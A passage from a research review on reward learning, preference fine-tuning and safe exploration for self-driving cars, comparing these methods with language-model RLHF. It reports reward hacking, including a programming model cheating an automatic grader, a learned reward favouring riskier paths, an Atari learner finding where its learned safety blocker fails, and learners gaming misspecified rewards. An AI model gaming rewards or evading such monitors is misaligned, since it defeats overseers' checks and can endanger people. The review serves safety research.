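*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its reward model takes one camera image and a planned path, and predicts PDMS (the written benchmark score), whether the path follows the navigation command, and whether it is legal. Most of the training labels came from rules, and a larger vision-language model supplied the legality labels. Because people did not compare any paths, the experiment tests whether a learned reward can substitute for a written one but provides no evidence about human preferences.

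The team fine-tuned one policy with three different rewards and tested it in reactive traffic in CARLA.

| Reward used in fine-tuning | Driving score | Routes finished successfully (%) | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5 | 42.9 |
| Learned PDMS | 51.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Written PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Written PDMS plus learned command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2 | 11.4 |

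The learned reward produced about three-quarters of the written reward's gain, although it had never been trained on CARLA images. The combination did best, which supports using rules for what they can measure and a learned model for the rest. The benchmark has only 220 routes, so the last two rows differ by about five successful routes. Comfort fell under all three rewards, and most where the driving score rose most. PDMS includes comfort, but nearly every path in the data behind the reward model gets the full comfort score, so the comfort term may have given the policies little guidance.

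In separate tests on recorded scenes, adding the learned command and legality scores to written PDMS slightly improved the collision scores of three planners and reduced their progress by between 0.2 and 0.8 points. That is a reasonable trade-off for safer driving, and it is not a sign of exploitation.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more worrying. A planner generated four paths per scene, and the reward model picked one. Compared with the planner's usual output, progress rose from 84.4 to 87.1, but the no-collision score fell from 98.4 to 98.0 and the time-to-collision score from 95.2 to 94.1. Picking by the true PDMS improved all three scores. The learned model's errors therefore favoured faster, riskier paths, even with only four to choose from. Reinforcement learning searches far more widely, but in the CARLA test the benefits outweighed any such errors.

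### A written score that rewarded blind driving

Anyone can read the formula for a written score, but the software that computes the score may not follow it. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested NAVSIM's extended score, EPDMS, on a planner that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. The planner scored 79.6 on 12,146 scenes, while the recorded human driving scored 74.0.

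The cause was a numerical fault in the step that reconstructs the car's speeds before the software scores a path. With certain versions of the supporting libraries, this step produced impossible speeds and sent the simulated car kilometres off the road. The human driver's path went through the same step and also left the road. EPDMS does not count offences that the human driver also committed, so in nearly every scene the blind planner was not penalised for leaving the road. The blind planner seemed to collide less often than the human driver, probably because its simulated car was typically tens of kilometres from the traffic. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty step, the blind planner scored 13.3 and the human 88.9.

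Wei and colleagues limit this finding to the software configuration they audited, and can't tell how many published results it affects. They didn't train a policy on the faulty score, but one trained on it would have had almost no incentive to stay on the road, and its developer would have seen excellent results.

Developers can check a reward without a training run by comparing the scores it gives to a competent planner and to one that can't see traffic. If the planner that can't see traffic scores higher, they shouldn't train on that reward. The check would work equally well on a learned reward.

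### Defences

The most common defence is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not raise the true score available at a given distance from the start, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found a similar trade-off in programming tasks. Without a penalty, the model cheated the automatic grader in 49.8 per cent of cases. A strong penalty suppressed the cheating but also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model's.

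Limiting the average KL can also miss a large change in a few scenes. If a policy goes from choosing a manoeuvre once in 10,000 times to always choosing it, the KL in the affected scenes rises by 9.2. If only one scene in a thousand is affected, the average KL rises by only 0.009. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal question-answering model whose accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent while its KL was still below 0.01. The test had only 84 questions, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

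Another defence is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and use the lowest score, or to lower the reward where their scores differ. This would help with the cyclist if at least one model scored squeezing past correctly. Earlier studies cited by Aouad and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation without eliminating it. Models with the same gap in their training data can make the same error. If the data includes only spoons that approach from the front, every model may give its highest score to a spoon at the back of the head.

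Fresh labels address that gap. In the cyclist example, a batch of 100 new clips from the policy with β = 0.2 would contain about two in which the car squeezes past, and raters who noticed them could correct the reward before the behaviour became more common. Tien and colleagues recommend repeated queries for this reason. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) takes a similar approach to training a traffic controller. A language model judges new comparisons drawn from the controller's recent behaviour, and the rewards of all stored experience are recalculated after each update of the reward model.

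Developers also need a measure of outcomes that is not used in training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the two curves developers usually watch, reward and KL, can both look healthy while quality declines. For driving, a separate measure could count collisions, departures from the road and red lights run in simulated traffic that reacts to the car. This measure is no longer independent if developers keep using it to choose between checkpoints, so they would need to save some scenes for a single final test.

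### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would train three copies of one policy with the same algorithm, scenes and amount of tuning, changing only the reward. One copy would train on written PDMS, another on a model that predicts PDMS, and the third on a model fitted to human comparisons of the same paths. Comparing the first two would show what is lost by learning the reward, and comparing the second and third would show what human judgement adds. *DriveReward* has already made the first comparison.

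Researchers would then save each policy at several distances from its starting point and measure outcomes that none of the rewards used. These should include crashes in reactive traffic, sometimes with pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles, and traffic offences identified by annotators who don't know which reward each policy was trained on. If one policy crashed in 1 per cent of these drives and another in 2 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 drives with each to detect the difference reliably. They should also repeat the training with several random seeds.

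If the human-trained reward keeps rising while crashes increase, the policy is exploiting it, just as it would exploit a written one. The distance at which crashes start to increase under each reward would show which can be optimised further before driving becomes less safe. If crashes keep falling under the human-trained reward after they start to rise under written PDMS, people have supplied something the formula lacks.

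## Can a policy learn what is dangerous without causing harm?

Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without causing serious harm in the process. This is nearly a contradiction, because an ordinary reinforcement learner learns to avoid an action only by trying it, or something similar, and losing reward. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that has to drive off a cliff to learn not to. To learn this without driving off the cliff, the car needs another source of information about the danger.

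### Three million kilometres without a crash

Even checking that a finished policy is safe takes a great deal of driving. If a car crashes at a rate of p per kilometre, the chance that it drives n kilometres without crashing is about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, which gives the rule of three: after n crash-free kilometres, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the crash rate is below 3/n. To show that crashes are rarer than one per million kilometres, testers need 3 million crash-free kilometres. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 40 km/h would take about a month to cover that distance. If one crash occurs, the required distance rises to 4.7 million kilometres.

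Good policies often fail this test. One that crashes on average once in 2 million kilometres, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of finishing without a crash. A bad policy will almost certainly fail, but only by crashing, so the test can cause the harm it is meant to rule out.

### Moving outward from a safe setting

One approach starts with behaviour known to be safe and moves away from it in small steps. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm for this, SafeOpt, and tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested setting a predicted performance μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger for settings unlike those already tested. The algorithm may try a setting only if

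μ − βσ ≥ the safety threshold

where β determines how cautious it is. Suppose the threshold is 0 and β is 2. A setting with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.3 has a lower bound of 0.2, so the algorithm may try it. A more distant setting with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.5 has a lower bound of −0.4, so it may not. If the nearer setting performs well, σ for the distant one might drop to 0.2, which raises its lower bound to 0.2 and makes it available.

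In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used a version of SafeOpt to tune two numbers in the position controller of a real quadrotor drone. They began with a poor but stable controller and let the algorithm choose from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. After 30 trials it had found a fast, smooth controller without trying any setting below the threshold. A standard optimiser would have started with the most uncertain combination, which makes the drone unstable.

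The safety proof requires a β large enough for the lower bound to hold, but the quadrotor experiment just set β to 2. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations chose β by a similar rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. A valid β depends on an upper limit for the function's norm, roughly a measure of how sharply the function varies, and they argue that engineers can't derive this limit from what they know about a machine. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), which reports the full experiments, a limit that is too low easily leads to unsafe trials, while one that is far too high can stop exploration altogether. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) addresses this problem by estimating the norm from data, with a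 safety proof for the resulting algorithm.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a simpler assumption, a limit on how fast performance can change with the setting. Suppose a tested setting measures 10 above the threshold, the measurement is off by at most 2, and performance changes by at most 100 per unit of the setting. Then every setting within 0.08 units of the tested one must be safe. An engineer can at least judge whether such a limit is plausible.

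Driving also involves states that change over time. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues trained a small neural network to balance a simulated pendulum. The algorithm collects data only inside a region from which the current policy can reliably bring the pendulum back upright. It started with a model that had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the region had grown considerably and the pendulum had never fallen.

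According to the paper, learning of this kind is impossible without assumptions. If a tiny change in an action could completely change the result, nothing learned inside the safe region would apply just outside it. A patch of black ice comes close to this. The method also checks safety on a grid of states. With 100 values per dimension, a pendulum needs 10,000 grid cells, but two cars, each described by its position, heading and speed, need 10¹⁶.

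Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid the grid by starting with a cautious policy learned from recordings or a simulator. The learner may take a new action only if

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy < limit

If the cost limit is 25 and the cost so far is 10, the learner may try an action whose estimated further cost is 12. If the estimate is 16, the cautious policy takes over. The estimate is higher for unfamiliar actions, where the learned model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method keeps expected cost within the limit throughout learning. They tested it in simulation and on real hardware. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe from the start and that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

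Methods designed to make learning safer can still fail. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduces falls while a simulated four-legged robot is training, but reports that it relies on a hand-designed safe region and a recovery controller that can fail. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a method for robots whose movements are partly random, most of the remaining safety violations came from poorly chosen settings in the method's Gaussian process.

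### A person who blocks dangerous actions

People can often recognise danger without a model of it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) had a person watch a learner play three Atari games for 4.5 hours each and replace any action about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. A network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over from them, much like a shield learned from examples.

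In Pong and Space Invaders, the learner caused no catastrophes and still played well. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Dying at the right moment in Road Runner lets the player repeat the level and collect more points. After 16 million frames, the learner had learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where an earlier Blocker failed to detect that it was about to die. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

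Learners trained for comparison were penalised heavily for each catastrophe but not blocked from causing one, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. The Pong learner seemed to forget the danger once it stopped encountering it. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A policy that keeps learning may therefore need its blocker permanently.

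The labour required is

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts, or about 4.4 hours. Once the learner had become careful, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. By the same formula, if a test car makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, a safety driver would have to watch for 120,000 hours, or about 60 working years, to see 120 mistakes. Dangerous driving also takes far more forms than the catastrophe in Pong, which was a paddle near the bottom of the screen.

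The person must also be able to react in time. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent, and they slowed the games down. Developers can turn a safety driver's interventions into preference pairs, as described earlier, but only if the driver notices the danger in time.

### Feedback on imagined behaviour

Another way to use human judgement is to show people accidents that never happened. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) describes a method called ReQueST. It first trains a model that predicts what will happen next, using recordings of random or safe behaviour. It then generates four kinds of imagined behaviour for a person to rate:

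- behaviour whose reward is uncertain,
- behaviour with a high predicted reward, which may reveal reward hacking,
- behaviour with a low predicted reward, which may be unsafe,
- behaviour unlike anything the person has rated so far.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method that trains a reward model on ratings of generated clips of hypothetical behaviour before the agent acts in the real environment. In a simple navigation task, with ratings from simulated users, the resulting agent never entered the trap it was supposed to avoid, while agents trained with earlier methods didn't learn that the trap was there. If the method searches too aggressively for informative behaviour, people may not be able to understand the clips, but if it favours realism too strongly, it may miss the interesting cases.

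Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST in a 3D world where an agent collects apples on a platform with open edges. Human contractors spent 160 hours trying to explore the world safely to provide data for the predictive model. Others spent 10 hours drawing curves to rate each moment of imagined clips. An ordinary reinforcement learner fell off the platform more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by the contractors. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary learner collected all three.

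The researchers still wrote some of the specification by hand. The contractors' curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so the best behaviour under those curves alone was to stand next to one. The researchers therefore added a programmed bonus for eating the apple.

Kazantzidis and colleagues, whose racing-game experiment appeared in the section on raters, found a faster way to generate clips. ReQueST needed over three minutes of computation for each 50-step clip, so they had a person drive in the learned simulator instead, for five minutes in total. Answering 500 comparison questions took about 66 more minutes. An ordinary reinforcement learner spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training, while theirs spent none because it trained entirely in the learned simulator. For the same amount of feedback time, comparisons led to higher game scores than labelling moments as good,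 neutral or unsafe.

The figure of zero excludes the 600 recorded drives used to build the simulator, which deliberately included some unsafe driving. Kazantzidis and colleagues say such recordings should contain past failures or controlled versions of them, such as a robot dropping a plastic cup instead of a porcelain one. However, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall and got an agent that was about as safe, probably because people could see the edge of the platform and mark down any approach to it. They acknowledge that some dangers give no such warning. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor is safe until its grip opens.

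### Learning from simulators and recordings

A policy can crash any number of times in a simulator, and Gigaflow's policy learned there to average 3 million km between incidents. This matches the distance the rule of three requires, but it is evidence about real roads only if the simulated road users behave like real ones. Saunders and colleagues consider accurate simulation of people infeasible for many tasks, and point out that tasks involving people are the most safety-critical. Yang and colleagues argue that it is more important for learned simulators to reproduce what determines the reward, such as collisions and the reactions of others, than to reproduce every pixel.

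Learning from recordings puts nobody at additional risk, but recordings contain only what people did. If expert drivers always brake early for a junction, their recordings don't show what happens to a car that brakes late. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recordings alone, therefore often penalises actions that are rare in the data. The policy then tends to avoid unfamiliar actions without learning which of them are dangerous.

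Checking such a policy is also difficult. Rahtz and colleagues note that without a simulator, running the policy may be the only way to estimate how safe it is. PreSa also learned from recordings, and its developers could discover its unsafe drives without causing harm only because they tested it in a simulator.

### What preference fine-tuning changes

Preference fine-tuning starts with a policy that can already drive. Many of the systems described earlier fine-tune it only on recorded scenes, so there is no physical risk until someone installs the finished policy in a car. If the policy does drive during fine-tuning, it makes far fewer mistakes than an untrained one would.

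The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy reduces the risk further. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty makes no path more than e^(1/β) times as probable as it was under the starting policy, where β is the strength of the penalty (not SafeOpt's caution setting). With β = 1, that factor is 2.7, so if the starting policy hardly ever chose a dangerous manoeuvre, the new policy will still hardly ever choose it, even if the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1.

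The same limit applies to good manoeuvres. Suppose a ladder falls off a lorry, and the only way to avoid a crash is to brake while moving onto the hard shoulder. No recorded driver has done this, and before fine-tuning the policy gives it a probability of one in a million. Even if this manoeuvre scores 1 and everything else scores 0, fine-tuning with β = 1 raises its probability to only about three in a million. With β = 0.1, the probability can rise by at most a factor of about 22,000, to about 2 per cent. Lowering β further would make the manoeuvre more likely, but it would also weaken the protection against errors in the reward.

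These figures assume that training finds the manoeuvre. A planner that samples eight paths each time it sees the scene would need about 125,000 visits, on average, to produce the manoeuvre once. Yang and colleagues emphasise that reinforcement learning can't improve behaviour that never appears in the samples, and that policies trained by imitation tend to stay close to their demonstrations. Comparisons have the same problem, because a rater who sees two paths that both hit the ladder can say which crash is milder but can't suggest the hard shoulder.

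A group of similar samples also gives the algorithm little to learn from. In GRPO, every advantage is zero if all eight paths get the same score. This happens in easy scenes, where every path is fine, and in the hardest ones, where every path crashes. When the scores differ by tiny amounts, the advantages are still as large as when they differ widely, and the policy may learn from noise. Some methods therefore limit updates from groups whose scores vary too little.

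Developers can widen the search by making the planner sample different manoeuvres, as DIAL does, or by adding examples of failures and recoveries, but someone has to choose which ones to include. A safety driver's interventions can supply responses that the policy would never have sampled, but they become rarer as the policy improves. In the Pong calculation, a careful learner raised the labour from 4 hours to 110 days, and the same reasoning applies to a competent imitator.

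### What developers can test beforehand

Developers can check several of these assumptions before a policy acts on a real road. They can test a fallback controller on a closed track by starting it repeatedly from the edge of the region it is supposed to handle. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time from such starting points. Developers could give a safety driver a similar test in a simulator, spacing the hazards hours apart because a person who expects one every minute will be unusually alert.

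A learned blocker needs a tougher test because the policy may search for its weaknesses. Saunders and colleagues tested their Pong Blocker on a learner they had trained to seek out catastrophes, and the Blocker stopped every attempt. Such a test has to run for a long time, though. The first Road Runner Blocker looked reliable for most of the 16 million frames before the learner found the corner where the Blocker failed.

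Developers can check the smoothness assumption by measuring how often new results fall outside the model's predicted range, but they can collect those results safely only where they already know the system is safe. They can check a simulator similarly, by having it predict the outcomes of recorded near misses left out of its training data. This doesn't verify its predictions for actions that nobody took, although crash tests with dummies and soft targets can check a few of those predictions.

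The contents of the recordings are easier to examine. Developers can list hazards from crash reports and count the examples of each in the recordings. They can also generate more and more paths for a scene and track the best score, a diagnostic that Yang and colleagues recommend. If the best score soon stops rising and is still poor, the policy's samples probably don't include a good response, and improving the ratings won't add one.

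None of these tests covers a hazard that is missing from the list, the simulator and the recordings, so the 3 million kilometres of real driving remain necessary. A safety driver can make this driving less dangerous, but a crash-free record would then reflect both the policy and the driver. To estimate how safe the policy is alone, developers would need a simulator they can trust to predict what would have happened without each takeover.

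## Do methods carry over between language models, driving and other control tasks?

A developer can usually tell whether a chatbot's answer is harmful by reading it, whereas checking that a driving system is safe can take millions of kilometres of test driving. Preference fine-tuning became standard practice for language models, and driving researchers then adopted it. Yang and colleagues trace much of driving's second-stage training to language models, but warn that driving "is not a direct transfer of these objectives". The quality of a drive has many dimensions, depends on context and emerges over a long time.

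### An answer and an action

Many methods for training language models carry over to driving. Both fields start with a policy trained by imitation, and some driving policies contain a small language model. People can compare two planned paths much as they compare two answers from a language model. The loss functions also work almost unchanged, because DPO needs only a probability for each path and GRPO needs only a score.

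The assumption about where situations come from does not carry over. In the usual set-up for a chatbot, the developer draws prompts x from a fixed collection D, and training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ], with x from D and y from π

For a car, x is the scene ahead, which the car's previous actions helped to create, so the distribution of scenes d_π changes whenever the policy changes. DPO compares two paths from the same scene, which is correct for a single choice. But two paths can look equally good for four seconds and leave the car in very different positions. Over a whole drive, the better path y is therefore the one with the higher r(x, y) + V(x′), where x′ is the scene at the end of the path and V is the return still available from there.

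A chatbot's developer can also generate several answers, screen them and show the user the best one, or none. A refusal may be unhelpful but rarely does harm. A moving car has no equally safe option, since stopping can cause a crash. A language model that sends emails or runs commands also loses this advantage, so the important distinction is whether anyone can withhold an output before it takes effect.

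As Yang and colleagues note, driving also leaves little time to generate many candidates and pick the best, a common way to improve a language model's answers. One version of the driving model in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) took 361 milliseconds to plan a path, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres. A faster version took 48 milliseconds, or 0.7 metres of travel.

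### A score of 90 and a success rate of 31 per cent

Open-loop driving tests work much like chat. The planner receives a recorded scene, outputs a path and is scored on it, and its choice doesn't affect the next scene. Yang and colleagues classify the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, the policy drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, among traffic that reacts to it.

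DriveDPO, which Shang and colleagues fine-tuned on preferences built from a written score, reached 90.0 on NAVSIM but finished only 30.6 per cent of the Bench2Drive routes successfully. The table compares it with three other systems, using figures collected by Yang and colleagues and by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*

| System | NAVSIM score (PDMS) | Bench2Drive driving score | Routes finished successfully (%) |
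|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 62.0 | 30.6 |
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 65.0 | 40.5 |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 78.8 | 57.7 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70.0 |

Measured by NAVSIM score, EvaDrive drives as well as recorded human drivers, who score 94.8, but it fails on three out of five routes on Bench2Drive.

Part of the difference comes from how the tests are scored. PDMS gives partial credit, while a route counts as successful only if the car finishes on time with no infractions. The driving score also gives partial credit, so it is a fairer comparison. DriveDPO's driving score is 62.0.

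Routes also last longer than scenes. DriveDPO lost about 3.4 points on NAVSIM for collisions and leaving the road, so it failed in roughly 3.4 per cent of scenes. A 150-metre route driven at 18 km/h takes 30 seconds, as long as seven and a half NAVSIM scenes. If each scene-length stretch had the same independent risk of failure, the car would complete about 77 per cent of routes. That is far above 30.6 per cent, so the extra time can't explain the whole gap.

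The two figures also come from different policies. Shang and colleagues trained one version of DriveDPO on NAVSIM's recordings of real streets and another on Bench2Drive's simulated data with game-engine graphics. Each Bench2Drive route contains a dangerous incident, and software has to turn the planned path into steering and braking, which adds errors that don't arise in NAVSIM. The closed-loop comparison includes no version without DPO, so it can't show whether the preference stage helped or hurt.

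Bench2Drive's results are not a pure measure of driving skill either. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that the benchmark's test towns also appear in the training data. Some newer systems also learned from recordings of PDM-Lite, a stronger expert than the one many earlier systems copied, so a higher score may reflect the better expert.

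The NAVSIM score, PDMS, is still informative. Wang and colleagues compared eight systems and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and the Bench2Drive driving score. In a separate set of seven systems, the distance between planned and recorded paths, an older open-loop measure, did not correlate significantly with the driving score.

The individual parts of PDMS correlated less strongly with the driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress but only 0.45 for avoiding at-fault collisions, the part that matters most for safety. The eight systems' collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little difference to rank them by. The driving score also rewards completing the route, so this comparison doesn't show how well the collision score predicts collisions in closed loop.

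SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight systems but came fifth on the driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say the test protocol reports slow driving separately from the driving score.

### Why good plans become bad drives

Two studies tried to separate the causes. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first kept the car's movements fixed and changed only the style of the camera images. The planners did much worse on unfamiliar images, but correcting how they encoded those images recovered most of the lost performance.

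The researchers then let the planners drive in simulation. A planner trained open-loop learns to produce a whole path several seconds long, but a car follows only the beginning of it before planning again. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results fell sharply once the simulation ran longer than one planned path. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the mismatch in objectives between training and driving is the main cause of the gap, and that better images alone would not close it.

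*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a more basic task, an ordinary turn at a junction. Six published models passed an average of 36 per cent of its 269 turns. Game-engine graphics cannot explain the failures, because the turns came from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from driving logs. The four models with a suitable NAVSIM score had produced good plans for 86 to 95 per cent of NAVSIM's turns, judged by a stricter rule. At-fault collisions with vehicles caused only about a tenth of the failures in *LaWanle*.

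The models could plan the turns. When placed at positions a human driver had passed through, one model planned a path more than a metre from the human's in 2 to 3 per cent of frames inside a junction. This rose to 12 per cent when it continued from its own positions. Small errors in direction mattered most. Rotating the car by 4 degrees towards the model's weaker side as the car entered the junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect.

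Gao, Gao and colleagues then trained a lane-keeping model to turn. Training on recordings raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19 to 51 per cent. The model then drove in that simulator while a teacher labelled the states it reached, as in DAgger, which raised the rate to 76 per cent. Over both stages, its pass rate also rose in the two simulators it had not trained in, from 11 to 56 per cent in one and from 3 to 47 per cent in the other.

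They also pushed the car off its line on purpose and taught it to return. The car learned to recover from these pushes but got no better at the turns it drove by itself, evidently because the artificial errors were too unlike its own. This mismatch matters for preference data too, because comparisons of paths from recorded scenes contain none of the positions that the policy will drive itself into.

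Performance still depends on the simulator. For five of the seven models, the developers had trained or reported results on one simulator. These five models passed an average of 64 per cent of the turns on that simulator and 36 per cent elsewhere.

### Takeovers with and without preferences

Some second-stage training does much better in closed loop. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TakeVLA, which raised an already strong model's driving score on Bench2Drive from 84.8 to 89.7 and its success rate from 64.8 to 73.7 per cent. Like TakeAD, the earlier system by Liu and colleagues, TakeVLA learns from expert takeovers, with the rule-based planner PDM-Lite as the expert.

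TakeVLA learns from expert takeovers without a preference loss. Before planning a path, the model writes a short description of what it should do, so the researchers could also train it on the second before each takeover by labelling those moments with warnings, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The model then trained in reconstructions of the takeover scenes, where its reward was minus its distance in metres from the expert's path, with another 30 subtracted for every step in which it overlapped another road user.

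Gao, Liu and colleagues added this practice because they think that fitting preferences doesn't encourage a policy to explore. The evidence for that is thin. In the first of three rounds, the takeovers, warnings and practice together raised the driving score by 3.0 points, of which the practice contributed 0.5. Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of one model at about 5 points. TakeVLA's total gain of 4.9 points is no larger than that, although its success rate and average time to collision also improved.

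TakeAD's final score was much lower, but it started from a much weaker model and gained more. We therefore can't tell from these two projects whether it is better to learn from takeovers through preferences or rewards. Unlike DriveDPO, both used data from situations the policy itself had caused.

The reward in TakeVLA is also a written specification. It penalises a step spent in a collision as much as a step spent 30 metres from the expert's path. Staying close to an expert was not enough to preserve the model's safety margin. When the researchers removed the collision term, the average time to collision fell from 8.2 to 7.5 seconds, below the 8.0 seconds the model had achieved before it practised.

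### From control to language: Safe RLHF

Methods have also moved from control to language models. A chatbot trained only to be helpful will answer dangerous questions, but one that refuses everything is useless. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated this trade-off as a constrained control problem. They asked raters separately which answer was more helpful, which was more harmful, and whether each was safe, rather than which was better overall.

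One network learned a reward from the first set of comparisons, and another learned a cost from the second set and the safety labels. The cost network treated each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. Ordinary comparisons lack this fixed reference point. A Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable penalty weight from constrained reinforcement learning, then balanced the reward against the cost during training.

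Raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately (69.0 and 66.5 per cent of the time, respectively) than when they made a single overall judgement (61.7 per cent). After three rounds of training, the share of answers to the test questions that people labelled harmful had fallen from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent. When GPT-4 rated the answers, the model gained 245 Elo points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 80 and 82 per cent of comparisons with the original model.

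These are large improvements, but the constraint only requires the average cost of answers to be at most zero. Dai and colleagues wanted this to hold for every answer, but reinforcement learning could not easily enforce that. In a robot's cost function, a harmless step usually has a cost of 0, but here a safe answer has a negative cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero, so harmless answers can offset a very harmful one.

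*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its cost limit, and seeks a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors to Safe RLHF. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO turns the problem into supervised training. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes. *Safe RLHF-V* extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images.

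*Certifiable Safe RLHF* found that the original cost model reacted more to words than to meaning. When asked how a character in a novel might pick a lock, a chatbot replied that this wasn't realistic without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model scored that reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe. The paper replaces the comparisons with plain safe and unsafe labels, and the adjustable penalty with a fixed one that applies only above the limit. It proves that the cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the penalty would have to be at least 1,000. The models in the paper were trained with a moderate penalty chosen without reference to R, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

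The choice between a fixed penalty and an adjustable one has therefore carried over with the method from control to language models. Transfer from language models back to driving has been less successful so far. In Gong and colleagues' driving tests, human evaluators judged Safe RLHF's drives safe less often than those of the other two methods.

### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

Other control tasks can show how much of this is specific to driving. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) studied simulated traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained learners on nine slightly wrong reward functions and scored their behaviour with the correct ones. They also varied the learners' ability, for example by changing network size or training time.

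In one traffic task, the learner controlled a car joining a motorway. The reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the true aim was a short average journey time. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road, because merging slowed the more numerous cars on the motorway. For example, 20 cars might all travel at 25 metres per second after a merge. If one car instead stays on the slip road and the other 19 travel at 30, the average speed rises to 28.5, although the stationary car never arrives.

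In about half of the nine cases, more capable learners earned more of the written reward but did worse on the true aim. In most of those, performance on the true aim dropped suddenly when the learner passed some level of ability. A developer who had tested only small networks would have seen both measures improve together and had no warning. None of the detectors tested, which compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, reliably caught such failures across the tasks.

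The study did not use human preferences, but they would probably have helped in some cases. A person would notice a car parked on the slip road if shown the whole junction, but not if shown only the motorway. In the epidemic task, one reward left out the political backlash against restrictions, which a clip of the simulation would show only if the designer had chosen to display it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used several of the same tasks to test the standard defence, a penalty for moving away from a trusted policy. They found that in control tasks the penalty worked better when it compared how often each policy visits each situation than when it compared the probabilities of their actions. The distinction matters for a car, because a tiny change in steering can lead to a completely different place, but it hardly matters for a single chat answer, because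 both policies receive the same prompts.

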